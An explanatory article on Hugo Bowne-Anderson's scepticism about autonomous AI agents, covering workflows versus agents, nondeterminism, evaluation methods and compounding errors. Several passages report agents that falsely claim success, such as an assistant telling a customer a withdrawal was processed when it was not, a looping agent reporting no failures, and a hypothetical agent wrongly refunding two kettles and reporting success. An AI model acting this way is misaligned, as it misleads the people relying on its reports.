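# Hugo Bowne-Anderson on AI hype and autonomous agents

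## Who is Hugo Bowne-Anderson, and what does he mean by an agent?

Hugo Bowne-Anderson is an independent data and AI consultant, teacher and podcast host who works from Sydney. He has argued that applications built on large language models tend to disappoint after the demo, and that most businesses do better with tightly constrained software and a person checking it than with AI agents working alone. Since early 2026 he has also published tutorials on building agents.

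Bowne-Anderson did research in biology, mathematics and physics at Yale until New York's data science meetups drew him into industry, he recalled in *Building Data Science with Foundation LLM Models* (2025), an episode of the Python programming podcast Talk Python To Me. He joined DataCamp, an online school for data skills, when it was a small startup. By the end of 2024, he had developed more than 30 DataCamp courses with over 3 million learners and had hosted the school's podcast, DataFramed, for two years, according to his biography on the sales page for Maven's *Building LLM Applications for Data Scientists and Software Engineers*. His more recent biographies put the number of learners at 6 million.

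He then took jobs at two software companies. At Coiled, he worked on Dask, a library that spreads Python calculations over many processors. At Outerbounds, which develops the machine learning tool Metaflow, he was Head of Developer Relations, which largely meant helping programmers find and use the product. He went freelance around the spring of 2024 and now does consulting, advising, teaching and developer relations for other firms.

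His podcast Vanishing Gradients first aired on 16 February 2022 and has passed 70 episodes. It is named after a problem in training neural networks, in which the signal that drives learning fades and the network stops improving. He told Talk Python To Me that he still calls it a data podcast, although people keep telling him to call it an AI one. A newsletter of the same name has about 13,000 readers, and a second podcast, High Signal, from the company Delphina, started in 2024. The technology publisher O'Reilly has run his essays since well before the current interest in AI. The older entries on its *Hugo Bowne-Anderson* page include pieces on causal inference and on labelling data by hand, and the newest is a 2026 tutorial on building an agent. The two articles most relevant to his view of AI products are *Escaping POC Purgatory* and *Beyond Prompt-and-Pray*. He brought from data science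 the habit of counting errors before trying to fix them, which he calls evaluation-driven development when applied to AI.

### Models, tools, workflows and agents

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces its output piece by piece from a prompt. It returns only text, so for it to look up an order or send an email, someone has to connect it to other software, usually through tool calls.

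To enable tool calls, a programmer gives the LLM a description of each available tool, stating its name, what it does and what inputs it takes. When a user's request seems to need a tool, the LLM returns a structured message naming the tool and the inputs instead of an answer. Ordinary code reads that message, runs the tool and sends the result back to the LLM, which then writes its reply. A single use of a tool therefore takes two calls to the LLM, and Bowne-Anderson said in *How To Build a General Purpose AI Agent*, a tutorial from early 2026, that this often confuses beginners. He also stressed the wording of the descriptions, since the LLM has little else to go on when it picks a tool. The LLM has no direct access to the database or the mail server, so the code that runs the tools is a natural place for a programmer to add checks.

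A system with several LLM calls and several tools needs some way to decide their order. In December 2024, *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, two engineers at the AI company Anthropic, distinguished workflows from agents on this basis, and many practitioners have since adopted the distinction. In a workflow, code written in advance sets the path that LLMs and tools follow. In an agent, LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Schluntz and Zhang recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents for tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps. They warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. For many applications, they wrote, one good LLM call with the right documents and examples in the prompt is enough. Anthropic earns money on each call, so advising people to make fewer calls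 went against its short-term interest.

People in Bowne-Anderson's circle apply this test to their own systems. His notes for a January 2026 episode, published in *Vanishing Gradients*, open with Eric Ma, who leads research data science at the drug company Moderna. Ma had audited the LLM applications that Moderna developed internally and concluded, using Anthropic's definition, that "we don't have agents".

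Bowne-Anderson's own definition is shorter. In October 2025 he described an agent on Talk Python To Me as an LLM plus tool calls in a loop, and on his website he now describes it as "just an LLM calling tools in a loop". The loop is a few lines of code. It sends the conversation so far to the LLM, runs any tool the LLM calls, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats until the LLM replies without calling a tool. He calls everything around the model the harness: the loop, the tools, the memory, the management of what goes into the prompt, and the safeguards.

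Bowne-Anderson did not invent this definition. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) prefers almost the same words, and Schluntz and Zhang had remarked that agents are typically just LLMs using tools in a loop. Anthropic's distinction depends on who controls the sequence of steps, while Bowne-Anderson's phrase is closer to a description of how to build an agent, and its "just" makes the term sound less impressive. Neither definition specifies how much freedom an agent has. In the same 2025 interview, he ranked AI help with programming on a scale from zero to seven. Level three is an agent in the programmer's editor that acts when asked, and level seven is one that watches software in use and reports problems nobody asked about. Both could be an LLM calling tools in a loop, but they differ in how long people leave them alone, which is what most of his scepticism is about.

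### One refund request, three designs

In *Five Mistakes Everyone Makes When Building AI Agents*, a free lesson from September 2026, Bowne-Anderson (2026) described a builder's first decision as choosing between a model call, a fixed workflow and an agent loop. For example, suppose a customer writes to a shop to request a refund for a kettle that arrived cracked. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days, and refunds over $100 need a manager's approval.

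With a single LLM call, a program puts the customer's message and the refund policy into a prompt, and the LLM drafts a reply. An employee looks up the order, corrects the draft before the customer sees it, and makes the payment. The LLM may misstate the policy, but it cannot pay anyone.

The workflow version automates more of the job. A first LLM call sorts the message by type, a step Anthropic calls routing (refund requests are among its examples). A second call extracts the order number and the reason for the complaint. Ordinary code then fetches the order, counts the days, compares the price with the $100 limit, and either pays the refund or passes the case to a manager. A last LLM call writes the reply. An LLM can still misread the order number, but it can't skip the 30-day test, because the code runs it. The workflow can't handle requests that its code has no path for. If a customer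 ordered two kettles and wants to exchange one and return the other, the best the system can do is hand the message to a person.

An agent would start with the message, the policy and tools for finding orders, asking the customer questions, issuing refunds and calling a manager. It might first look up the customer's orders, find two kettles and ask which one is cracked. After the customer answers, it refunds that one and arranges the exchange for the other. The attraction is that nobody had to write down that sequence in advance. But the 30-day rule is now a sentence in a prompt. The LLM will usually follow it but may not on some runs, because the same input can produce different outputs (nondeterminism). It could refund both kettles and report success.

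A programmer can fix much of this by putting the rule inside the refund tool, so that the code refuses any payment after 30 days regardless of the LLM's output. The system is still an agent by either definition, but code now makes the decision that costs money. This is close to what Bowne-Anderson and a co-author have called structured automation, in which an LLM interprets the customer's request and tested code carries it out. The line between workflow and agent is therefore less clear in practice than in the definitions. Anthropic's engineers used refunds as an example of routing, which is a workflow, but they also named customer support as one of two especially promising uses for agents, partly because code can handle the refund and it is easy to tell when a case is resolved. The definitions can classify a system, but whether it was the right choice depends on how varied the requests are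 and how much a wrong payment costs.

### What he doubts

Bowne-Anderson builds with AI but distrusts claims of autonomy. In the 2025 interview, he called AI-assisted programming "absolutely groundbreaking" and said he used the AI code editor Cursor every day, probably a bit too much. He also told listeners to read any important code it wrote, and warned that they could get less done in a day with AI than in a day without it. He complains about products that work in demonstrations but fail for users, products whose performance nobody measured, and LLMs that control steps a few lines of code would handle better. He also teaches people to build agents. In *Build AI Agents That Survive the Enterprise*, a free series in July, Bowne-Anderson (2026) described one popular way of running agents in loops as sometimes useful and sometimes "an LLM grading its own homework with extra steps".

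Bowne-Anderson has said little or nothing in public about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI systems escape human control or cause harm on a vast scale. The wider worries that came up in his hour-long interview with Talk Python To Me were energy use and jobs. He wanted a larger public conversation about energy use and suggested smaller models. He expected AI to displace jobs but was excited about the new ones to come. The safety advice in his tutorial is practical. He warns that an agent allowed to run commands on a computer could delete every file on it, and advises running it in an isolated environment. None of this shows that he dismisses catastrophic risk. He may have an opinion he hasn't published, and his criticism of agents doesn't support either side of that argument.

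### How to read the record

Much of what circulates under his name is not strictly his own. The safest evidence of his views is what he signed alone, such as the agent tutorial, followed by what he said as a guest on other people's shows, where he spoke for himself but off the cuff. Co-written work shows what he was willing to put his name to, but not which author a phrase or argument came from. He co-wrote *Beyond Prompt-and-Pray*, the source of his best-known case against leaving business rules to a prompt, with Alan Nichol of Rasa. Rasa sells software for building conversational assistants, and a company like that can supply the design the article favours.

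Course descriptions need more care because people write them to sell. They are good evidence of what he taught and when, but weak evidence about the world. The sales page for his first course, for example, says that AI prototypes "often fail to scale" but gives no count. Some descriptions are also joint work. The page for *Forget Agents! Let's build a workflow instead* (Bowne-Anderson and Turnbull, 2026), a free lesson in March, says that agents had become "a little full of themselves". Either Bowne-Anderson or Doug Turnbull, a search specialist, could have written that line, and the page mainly advertises Turnbull's own course on search with agents.

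The most likely mistake in describing Bowne-Anderson's views is to credit him with his guests' claims. He usually opens his episode notes with a striking quotation from the guest, then lists the guest's claims in his own words, so a hurried reader can easily make this mistake. His guests don't all hold the same position, and hosting them doesn't commit him to their views. Less than four weeks after Ma reported that Moderna had no agents, Wes McKinney, who created the data library pandas, was on the show describing agents that now write the code.

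He also has money at stake, because he sells courses on building AI software. In January 2025 he and Stefan Krawczyk, who then headed a company making open-source tools for AI applications and agents, began teaching their first course on Maven, a platform for live online classes. It cost $800 a place and offered to help students turn prototypes into working products. After the last cohort, in spring 2026, he turned to agents. In July he charged between $350 and $500 for *Build AI Agents from First Principles*, a workshop built around a customer service agent much like the one in the refund example. His next course, *Build Your Agentic Software Factory*, taught with the software engineer Eleanor Berger, costs $750 and runs in March 2027. Students will set up agents that write software in the background, "without needing to write or review every line of code".

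A teacher of reliable AI gains when people believe that AI is unreliable but fixable, and a teacher of agents gains when people want agents. These incentives favor different views, so it is hard to attribute his to either one. His ties to suppliers are more direct. The sales page for the latest version of the first course, Bowne-Anderson and Krawczyk's *Building AI Applications for Data Scientists and Software Engineers*, offered students $500 in credit with the cloud computing firm Modal, $500 with Pydantic's monitoring service Logfire and $250 with the database company Chroma. Charles Frye of Modal, Samuel Colvin of Pydantic and Jeff Huber of Chroma have all spoken to his students and appeared on his podcast. When he or these guests recommend monitoring an AI system or improving its document search, they may well be right, but some of them sell tools for doing so.

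## Why does he think AI applications disappoint after the demo?

Monitoring and search tools like these are for teams whose AI product impressed people in a meeting and then stalled. Bowne-Anderson and Krawczyk described the problem in *Escaping POC Purgatory*, which O'Reilly published in 2025. POC stands for proof of concept, a rough version that shows an idea can work. Somebody quickly builds one that answers a few questions about the company's documents, and management gets excited. Then other people try it and find that it is slow and inconsistent, and that it sometimes makes things up. They wrote that excitement about generative AI peaks at the demo, whereas it builds steadily for traditional software.

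A demo makes the product look better than it is, partly because the person giving it picks the questions. Bowne-Anderson and Krawczyk gave two main causes for the later disappointment. LLM applications take in messy real-world material, such as badly scanned documents and customers' half-finished sentences. They are also nondeterministic, which the two writers call "flip-floppy". The article also describes two practical burdens. Every round of changes takes computing and staff time, and the people who judge the output often work in legal, brand or support, where tone and risk matter as much as function.

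The evidence for this pattern is the authors' experience with "dozens of companies". Bowne-Anderson made the same case in the Catalog and Cocktails podcast episode *How to Get Out of AI Proof-of-Concept Purgatory with Hugo Bowne-Anderson* (April 2025), which is about "why most AI applications fail to make it past the demo stage". Neither the article nor the episode notes give a count to support "most".

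### Same input, different output

The complaint that an LLM keeps changing its answer covers three separate effects. The best known is random sampling. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. If someone asks whether the cracked kettle qualifies for a refund, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "No" 30%, about three replies in ten will begin with "No". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one, which should make the output repeatable.

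In practice it often doesn't, because of small numerical differences between runs. In September 2025, Horace He traced most of the problem to the way servers batch requests from many users, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The fastest way to split up the sums depends on the size of the batch, so the order of addition can change. The order affects the result because computers keep a limited number of digits. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, which do thousands of sums at once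 and were thought to finish them in an unpredictable order.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines, an AI lab, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The lab then rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change made the software slower. In a test on a smaller model, the standard version took 26 seconds and the best repeatable version took 42. The developers of SGLang, a program for running LLMs on servers, built on the method the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

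*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that tiny rounding differences early in a reasoning model's working can lead to different chains of thought and change its accuracy as well as its phrasing. Engineers can remove both the random draw and the rounding differences if they control the server and accept slower replies. A company that rents a model over the internet has to rely on its supplier to remove the rounding differences.

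Neither fix helps when people word the same request differently. One customer writes that the kettle "arrived cracked" and another that it "has a crack, only got it Tuesday". These inputs differ, so a perfectly repeatable system could still pay one customer and refuse the other. Bowne-Anderson and Krawczyk discuss this under the heading of nondeterminism, though strictly speaking it is a different problem. They also say that inputs are rarely identical, which suggests that sensitivity to wording matters more to a business than the other two effects.

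A repeatable answer can still be wrong. If the LLM misreads the refund policy, a repeatable system will misread it the same way every time it gets that message. Some variation is also harmless. Queens and New York City are both correct answers for Feynman's birthplace, since Queens is in the city. Repeatability mainly helps engineers replay a failure exactly while they look for the cause. They still have to check the system's answers to learn how often it is right.

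### An education start-up

This checking is the core of evaluation-driven development, the remedy that *Escaping POC Purgatory* proposes. In this approach, testing and monitoring guide every change from the start. The article's example is an education start-up that wanted to let students query its course materials.

The first version was about 100 lines of Python using OpenAI and LlamaIndex, a library that connects LLMs to documents. The team added a web search tool and called the result an agent. They tried various prompts and models and kept whichever seemed better. But they couldn't easily see what prompt LlamaIndex was sending or how it split the documents into passages, so they went back to plain code.

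The consultants then asked who the product was for, when those people would use it, and how the team would measure success. The team said students would use it for any question the documents could answer, and that success meant a student finding the answer helpful. That was too broad to test. On the consultants' advice, the team focused first on its own staff as users and on common questions about course content, timelines and instructors. It kept helpfulness as the measure, while recognising that this included clarity, tone and correctness, among other things.

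The team had no users yet, so it wrote a few questions by hand and had an LLM generate more to suit typical users, about 50 in all. Subject experts read the logged answers in a spreadsheet, marked each one helpful or not, and gave a reason. The system did well on course content and less well on timelines, so the team knew what to work on next. One of the authors also asked the system which documents it had access to. Systems like this usually fail that question, because they look for passages that resemble it and no passage lists the whole collection. Changing the standing instructions in the prompt fixed this.

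The team built an automated test only after that. They generated 100 interactions, had experts accept or reject the answers, and used the accepted ones as the test set. The test checked whether each new version found the right documents, how closely its answers matched the accepted ones, how long they took, and how much they cost. It also checked for invented facts and overconfidence. When an answer matched poorly, a reviewer checked whether it was bad or just phrased differently. Finding the wrong document pointed to a problem in how the system split or searched the files. The team also had to adjust the pass marks after looking at what the test was rejecting.

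The method has two weaknesses. A test set made only of accepted answers covers questions the system could already handle, so it is better at showing when something that worked has broken than at revealing new weaknesses. Student questions written by an LLM are also likely to be tidier than real ones, even though messy input was half of the original diagnosis. Logging real use, which the authors recommend, would help with both problems.

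A footnote describes the start-up as a composite of several real engagements and discussions, and the article gives no before-and-after scores. The example illustrates well how to apply the method, but it can't prove that the method works.

Bryan Bischof, head of AI at the venture capital firm Theory Ventures, described using an LLM to classify about 100,000 items in a May 2026 podcast interview, *It's Tuesday and your tech stack is obsolete (again). Now what?* He labelled 100 items by hand to test it, and it got roughly 65% right. He let several models study the errors and rewrite the prompt, which raised the score to 68%. Then he read the prompt himself, was appalled, wrote a new one and reached 78%. Looking at the data also revealed foreign-language items that the system was failing to put in their own class. This is one person's account of one task, but it supports the advice to read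 the outputs.

### Six hours with data agents

Bischof was also the guest on episode 72 of Vanishing Gradients, which Bowne-Anderson released on 20 March 2026. They discussed America's Next Top Modeler, a contest Bischof ran in late 2025 to test whether AI agents could do a data scientist's work. About 150 people brought whatever AI tools they liked and spent six hours answering questions about a fictional business. Its records consisted of database tables, system logs and 750,000 PDFs. The median score was 23 out of 65.

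Bowne-Anderson says in *Benchmarking AI Agents for Real Data Science* that participants had the full data and ten practice questions with solutions for the first two hours. Three scored rounds followed, each with new questions. Every question imitated a business request but had a single checkable answer. One was to find the product with the most seasonal sales, where "seasonal" meant that three consecutive months brought in more than half of the year's total. Participants uploaded their answers, and a program marked them.

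The PDFs caused the most trouble. One question required finding every PDF that contained a particular item and adding up a number from those files. Bischof thought nobody had solved it. The task is easy if an LLM first extracts the relevant fields from each PDF into a table, but agents didn't do this unless someone told them to. Before the recording, Bowne-Anderson tried the ten practice questions using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, and got four or five right.

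Participants could resubmit as often as they liked and lost nothing for a wrong answer, which Bischof considers a design flaw. An agent with a one in five chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. If a wrong answer had lost participants as many points as a right one earned, submitting would have raised their expected score only when the answer was more likely to be right than wrong, and they would have needed some way to judge that. The most successful participants steered general-purpose coding agents by hand and submitted a lot of answers.

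A business has no marking program to check whether a guess is right. Bischof called agents "the supreme bullshitters" because they can produce reasonable-looking work that has nothing to do with the question. His scores therefore probably overstate what the same agents could have done unsupervised. The scores are also hard to compare with human work, because a principal data scientist took part without any AI but Bowne-Anderson's account doesn't include that score. A result of 23 might be poor or respectable for six hours.

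The announcement for the livestream, Vanishing Gradients' *America's Next Top Modeler*, is blunter: "Even the world's best engineers struggled to move the needle." Bischof was more hopeful. In the May interview, he rejected both the idea that data agents are useless and the idea that better models have made the problem trivial. He believes careful work on the harness is worthwhile, though he admitted he was biased, having spent two years building a data agent.

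### Did the industry oversell AI?

Bischof invited people who claimed their data agents were excellent. Some never turned up, others came and quietly left, and a few did quite well. This is anecdotal evidence that people oversell AI products.

In *Beyond Prompt-and-Pray*, an O'Reilly article from around the start of 2025, Bowne-Anderson and Nichol also saw a "growing consensus that the era of scaling laws is coming to an end". Scaling laws describe how models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The article adds that companies betting on ever more powerful LLMs were beginning to see diminishing returns.

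Results from the next two years counted against that claim. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November 2026 a new model had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it out so that a computer could check every step. The same model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

Forecasters made the same mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Hype about what models would soon be able to do was closer to the truth than most of the scepticism. Company leaders were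 only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18.

Bowne-Anderson and Nichol could reply that they meant only the gains from making models bigger. A result like the Fermat proof can't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from new training methods, more computing time per answer or better harnesses. Todd thinks all four have kept working. But the article's warning would still have misled a company deciding in early 2025 whether to count on better models, because the company had little reason to care where the improvement came from.

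Doubts about finished products have held up better, at least for data work. The median participant in Bischof's contest earned about a third of the points, and Bowne-Anderson got no more than half of the practice questions right. In May 2026 Bischof said models had become much better at coding but data agents hadn't improved quite as much. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

Someone can believe that models are improving very fast and still doubt that a particular product is ready to sell. If an agent answers only half of a company's questions correctly, a customer needs to know which answers are right. *Escaping POC Purgatory* is about how to find that out, so its argument doesn't depend on progress slowing down. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they may not make the remaining ones much easier to find. Bowne-Anderson remarked in his account of the contest that nobody can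 really question an agent about how it reached an answer, the way they would question a junior data scientist.

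## Why does he prefer workflows to autonomous agents?

Finding an LLM's mistakes takes work, so Bowne-Anderson would rather give it fewer decisions to make. He and Nichol argued for this approach in *Beyond Prompt-and-Pray*, their O'Reilly article about conversational systems that act on a company's data and software. The article doesn't cover tools that only write things, such as emails and slide decks.

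They call a common way of building these systems "prompt and pray." A team collects the relevant documents, writes a prompt explaining the task, asks the LLM for a plan or a reply, and trusts the result. The company's rules then exist only as sentences in the prompt. The article opens with an assistant that tells a customer it has processed an urgent withdrawal when it hasn't, because the LLM misread some technical documentation. They say that companies live with such failures daily, but they don't name any of these companies.

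They complain that prompt and pray is unreliable, inefficient, hard to debug and insecure. Because LLMs are nondeterministic, two customers with the same problem may get different treatment. The LLM also works out a new plan for every conversation, which requires several calls, takes time and costs money. When something goes wrong, developers can do little except reword the prompt and try again. If each call feeds the next, they have to read back through the whole chain to find the mistake. On security, the article cites a warning from OWASP, a software security organisation, against "excessive agency", which means letting an AI system decide too much for itself.

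Better models help least with security. An LLM that follows the refund policy 999 times in 1,000 may be good enough for honest customers, but a dishonest customer can keep sending messages until the LLM breaks the policy.

### "You messed up my order"

The article's remedy is structured automation, and its example is a customer who writes, "Hey, you messed up my order!" With prompt and pray, the LLM interprets the complaint, chooses which company systems to call, and improvises a solution. With structured automation, the LLM only handles the conversation. It asks the customer what is missing, and ordinary code then checks whether the items shipped separately, are still on their way or were out of stock, and decides whether to offer a refund, a new shipment or something else. If the code needs more information, the LLM asks for it.

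An LLM can still help write the workflow, as long as developers test the code before customers use it. The slogan for this is "Generate once, run reliably forever". "Forever" is too strong, because someone will have to update the code when the shop changes its refund policy. Updating a prompt takes only one new sentence, but nobody can be sure that the LLM will follow it.

Rasa makes a similar argument in a blog post about password resets. A company already knows the steps for resetting a password, so asking an LLM to work them out is slower, more expensive and less reliable than writing them down. Rasa accepts that letting an LLM choose the steps might be reasonable if they change with every user. The post also promotes Rasa's own product, and the O'Reilly article ends with advice to look for platforms that support structured automation, but the point about passwords is still right.

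Bowne-Anderson and Nichol say the LLM can improvise when a request is rare or low-risk, since nobody can write code for every strange request. The team logs those conversations, looks for patterns, and writes workflows for the types that become frequent or important. An LLM can draft the workflow code from examples of successful conversations. Sensitive cases go to a person, along with the full history. In the kettle example, the shop might let the LLM handle a few combined exchanges and refunds, then write a workflow for them once it had seen enough examples.

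This is a sensible way to run a help desk, but it solves only part of the problem. Something has to decide that a request is low-risk before the LLM improvises, and if an LLM does the sorting, the company is again trusting it with an important decision. Some high-risk requests also never become frequent enough to justify a workflow, so the company has to keep paying people to handle them.

### How errors multiply

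Bowne-Anderson and Nichol also make a numerical argument. They cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for the claim that even the best models called functions correctly well under 90% of the time. Suppose a model does manage 90%, and a task needs five calls in a row. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the system fails more than 40% of the time. Longer tasks make small differences in reliability matter much more:

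| Success per step | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

The calculation holds only if the system never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that code detects every failed step and has the LLM retry it once. Both attempts fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so each step succeeds 99% of the time and the chain of five succeeds 95% of the time. But if the code detects only half of the failures, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the chain 75%.

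Both versions also assume that every step has the same error rate and that errors are independent. But an LLM that misread the refund policy once may well misread it again, so a retry would help little. Errors that occur together can also make the original figure too pessimistic. If the same confusing 10% of messages made every step fail, and all other messages went through, the chain would succeed 90% of the time.

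Later measurements suggest that 90% is far too low an estimate of the success rate per step for some kinds of work. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR found that the best models' horizons grew from about one hour in March 2025 to many hours by late 2026. If an agent with a 24-hour horizon fails at a constant rate, it has a 97% chance of getting through any one hour of work. An agent that had only a 90% chance of getting each step right and couldn't recover from errors would almost never finish a 24-hour task.

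But a shop can't run its refunds on a system that works half the time. At the same constant rate, the agent with a 24-hour horizon would reach 95% reliability only on tasks under two hours. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check. A coding agent can run its tests, see an error and try again, which is close to the retry in the calculation. When a customer service agent refunds the wrong kettle, the payment goes through and no error message appears. The argument that errors multiply is therefore weak for coding and much stronger for work where mistakes go unnoticed.

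Errors also compound in workflows that contain several LLM calls. The refund workflow described earlier made three calls, and if each succeeded 90% of the time, all three would succeed only 73% of the time. A workflow does better when the code between the calls catches mistakes, for instance by rejecting an order number that doesn't exist.

### Five patterns to try before an agent

In mid-2025, the newsletter Decoding ML published a blunter article by Bowne-Anderson, *Stop Building AI Agents*. According to daily.dev's summary, he thought developers used agents too often, and recommended five simpler patterns that are more reliable and easier to debug. Anthropic had described the same five patterns in *Building effective agents*.

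In prompt chaining, each LLM call's output becomes the next call's input, in a fixed order. One call might write a document and a second translate it. Routing, the sorting step in the refund workflow, can also save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a better one.

Parallelization means running several model calls at once. The calls can divide the work, such as the pages of a document, or all do the same job and vote. Anthropic suggests using several prompts to check the same code for security flaws. If three independent calls each miss 20% of flaws, and the system reports anything that even one of them finds, it misses only 0.8%. But if each call also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound code, the system raises one on 14%. Requiring two votes would reduce false alarms but miss more flaws. Three calls to the same model are likely to miss some of the same flaws,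 so the real gain is smaller.

In the orchestrator-worker pattern, one LLM splits a task into parts, gives them to other LLM calls and combines the results. It suits research questions, where nobody knows in advance which searches will be useful. It is also the closest of the five to an agent, because an LLM decides what the parts are. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call produces a draft and another checks it, and the draft goes back for changes if it isn't good enough. The code should limit the number of rounds, since the draft might never pass.

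Bowne-Anderson's article disagrees with Rasa, his co-author's company, about prompt chaining. Rasa's post lists chaining among the techniques that may really be "prompt and pray". If only LLM output passes from one call to the next, Rasa is right, and errors multiply as they do in an agent. Chaining helps when code checks each result before passing it on.

The article allows agents where a person supervises and the task needs flexibility. It advises against them in stable business systems that must behave the same way every time. By this test, an analyst could use an agent to explore new sales figures, but a payroll department shouldn't use one.

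### Objections from people who use agents

Readers argued about the article on the technology forum Hacker News in July 2025, in the thread *What to build instead of AI agents*. A developer called ilaksh used to build systems the way Bowne-Anderson recommends, because models were bad at choosing tools. But ilaksh said that with the best models of mid-2025, agents were now better for most uses, and that the article was about a year out of date. Another reader, bonzini, replied that relying on a model you don't control to be good enough is "faith not engineering". Models have improved a lot since then, which supports ilaksh's view. But however good the model is, bonzini's point still applies that a company can't be sure its process works if it has never written the process down.

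A user called lmeyerov, who works with teams that respond to security incidents, made a stronger objection. These teams have so many alerts and so few people that most alerts never get a serious investigation. Scripts don't help much, because the alerts vary too much and keep changing. According to lmeyerov, one set of plain-language instructions for an agent could do the work of about 100 scripts. Even an agent that makes mistakes could be a large improvement over no investigation at all. Bowne-Anderson's advice fits best where a company already does the job reliably and an agent could make it worse.

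Another reader, btown, doubted the article's diagnosis of one failure, in which the coordinator of a multi-agent system gave up when tasks weren't clearly defined. The article recommended using ordinary code to do the coordinating, but btown wondered whether clearer prompts and tool descriptions would have fixed the problem. The article doesn't appear to include a test of that.

Tim Dettmers, a professor who spent three years in factory automation in Germany, made the case for agents in a January 2026 blog post. After eight months of using the coding agent Claude Code, he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that people who don't use them will be left behind. An AI model wrote over 95% of the post, mostly from his spoken notes. He built his students a tool that finds related research papers, and took about two hours to build another that gives them cheap access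 to leading models.

Dettmers nevertheless calls full autonomy hype. He prefers short bursts of agent work with feedback in between, because agents left alone until they finish usually produce work that isn't good enough. His attempt to automate email failed because it didn't save him time. If he takes a minute to read an email and 30 seconds to answer it, an agent can save at most the 30 seconds, and he loses those reading and correcting its draft. He still recommends trying to automate some tasks when the attempt will probably fail, because people learn from the failures how to automate harder things later.

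So Dettmers and Bowne-Anderson disagree less than their slogans suggest. Dettmers usually both uses and supervises his own agents, the arrangement that *Stop Building AI Agents* permits. Neither recommends letting an agent deal with a company's customers unsupervised.

### What companies report

The O'Reilly article drew its field evidence from a database of over 400 LLM deployments, compiled by Alex Strick van Linschoten and colleagues at ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems. Bowne-Anderson and Nichol wrote that the database showed structured automation delivering much more value "across the board". The passage they quoted makes a more modest claim, that successful deployments tended to be more constrained, and gives two examples. Lindy.ai became more reliable after it moved from open-ended prompts to structured workflows, and Rexera used decision trees to limit what its agents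 could do. Neither example is a controlled comparison of workflows and autonomous agents.

ZenML's *LLMOps in Production* (2025) reports that the database had 457 entries in January 2025. Strick van Linschoten (2025) added 287 more that July and observed that agents were finally doing real work, but that the successful ones handled narrow tasks under nearly constant human supervision. Only about 20% of the agent cases truly involved several agents.

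Some entries in the same batch, however, describe companies that gave their systems more autonomy. 11x, which sells an AI sales representative, tried a workflow before settling on a hierarchy of agents, and says its messages get a 2% reply rate, the same as human salespeople's. The file storage company Box replaced a simple document-processing pipeline with several agents when customers' files proved too complex for it. Aomni, another sales software company, removes safeguards as models improve, on the principle "don't bet against the model".

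By late 2025, ZenML had found agents that completed work on their own. The most useful example in its report, *What 1,200 Production Deployments Reveal About LLMOps in 2025*, is Ramp's agent, which approves more than 65% of expenses without a person. The agent gives reasons with citations, passes a case to a human when it is unsure, and lets customers choose how much it may decide. The report also says that Manus, a general-purpose agent, typically makes around 50 tool calls per task. If each call succeeded 90% of the time and Manus couldn't recover from errors, it would finish about one task in 200. ZenML doesn't give Manus's actual success rate, but it is probably higher, since a product that failed that often would have few customers.

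Companies and their suppliers wrote most of these accounts. They have reasons to publicise impressive agents and keep quiet about any that embarrass them, so the database can't show how often either design fails.

Eric Ma's audit at Moderna, which found no agents, is one company's experience too. According to the notes to episode 66 of Bowne-Anderson's podcast, Moderna's LLMs do a lot of tedious work for scientists, such as turning archived documents into the required formats. Ma recommends trying ordinary code or a simpler statistical model before an LLM, and matching the amount of testing to the consequences of an error. A low-stakes tool may need only a quick informal check, while anything that affects patient safety needs a thorough study of its mistakes. A drug company is unusually cautious, for good reason. The audit shows that Moderna got useful results without agents, but not that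 agents would have failed there.

In episode 70, from February 2026, Strick van Linschoten described a company that spent almost $50,000 because an agent went into an infinite loop and people forgot about it for a month. The agent reported no failures. A limit on steps or spending would have prevented this. *Building an internal agent*, an engineering blog post about one company's system, describes ordinary code that runs the loop and stops it if the LLM uses tools too much. A company could make the same mistake with an evaluator-optimizer workflow if it set no limit on the rounds. Strick van Linschoten also warned about agents that report success when they have failed, and a spending limit wouldn't catch those failures.

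According to the notes to that episode, the most successful teams tear out and rebuild their agent systems every few weeks as models improve. That is hard to reconcile with "run reliably forever", at least for the parts of a system that make up for a weak model. Other parts, such as a rule against refunds after 30 days, don't become obsolete when a better model comes out.

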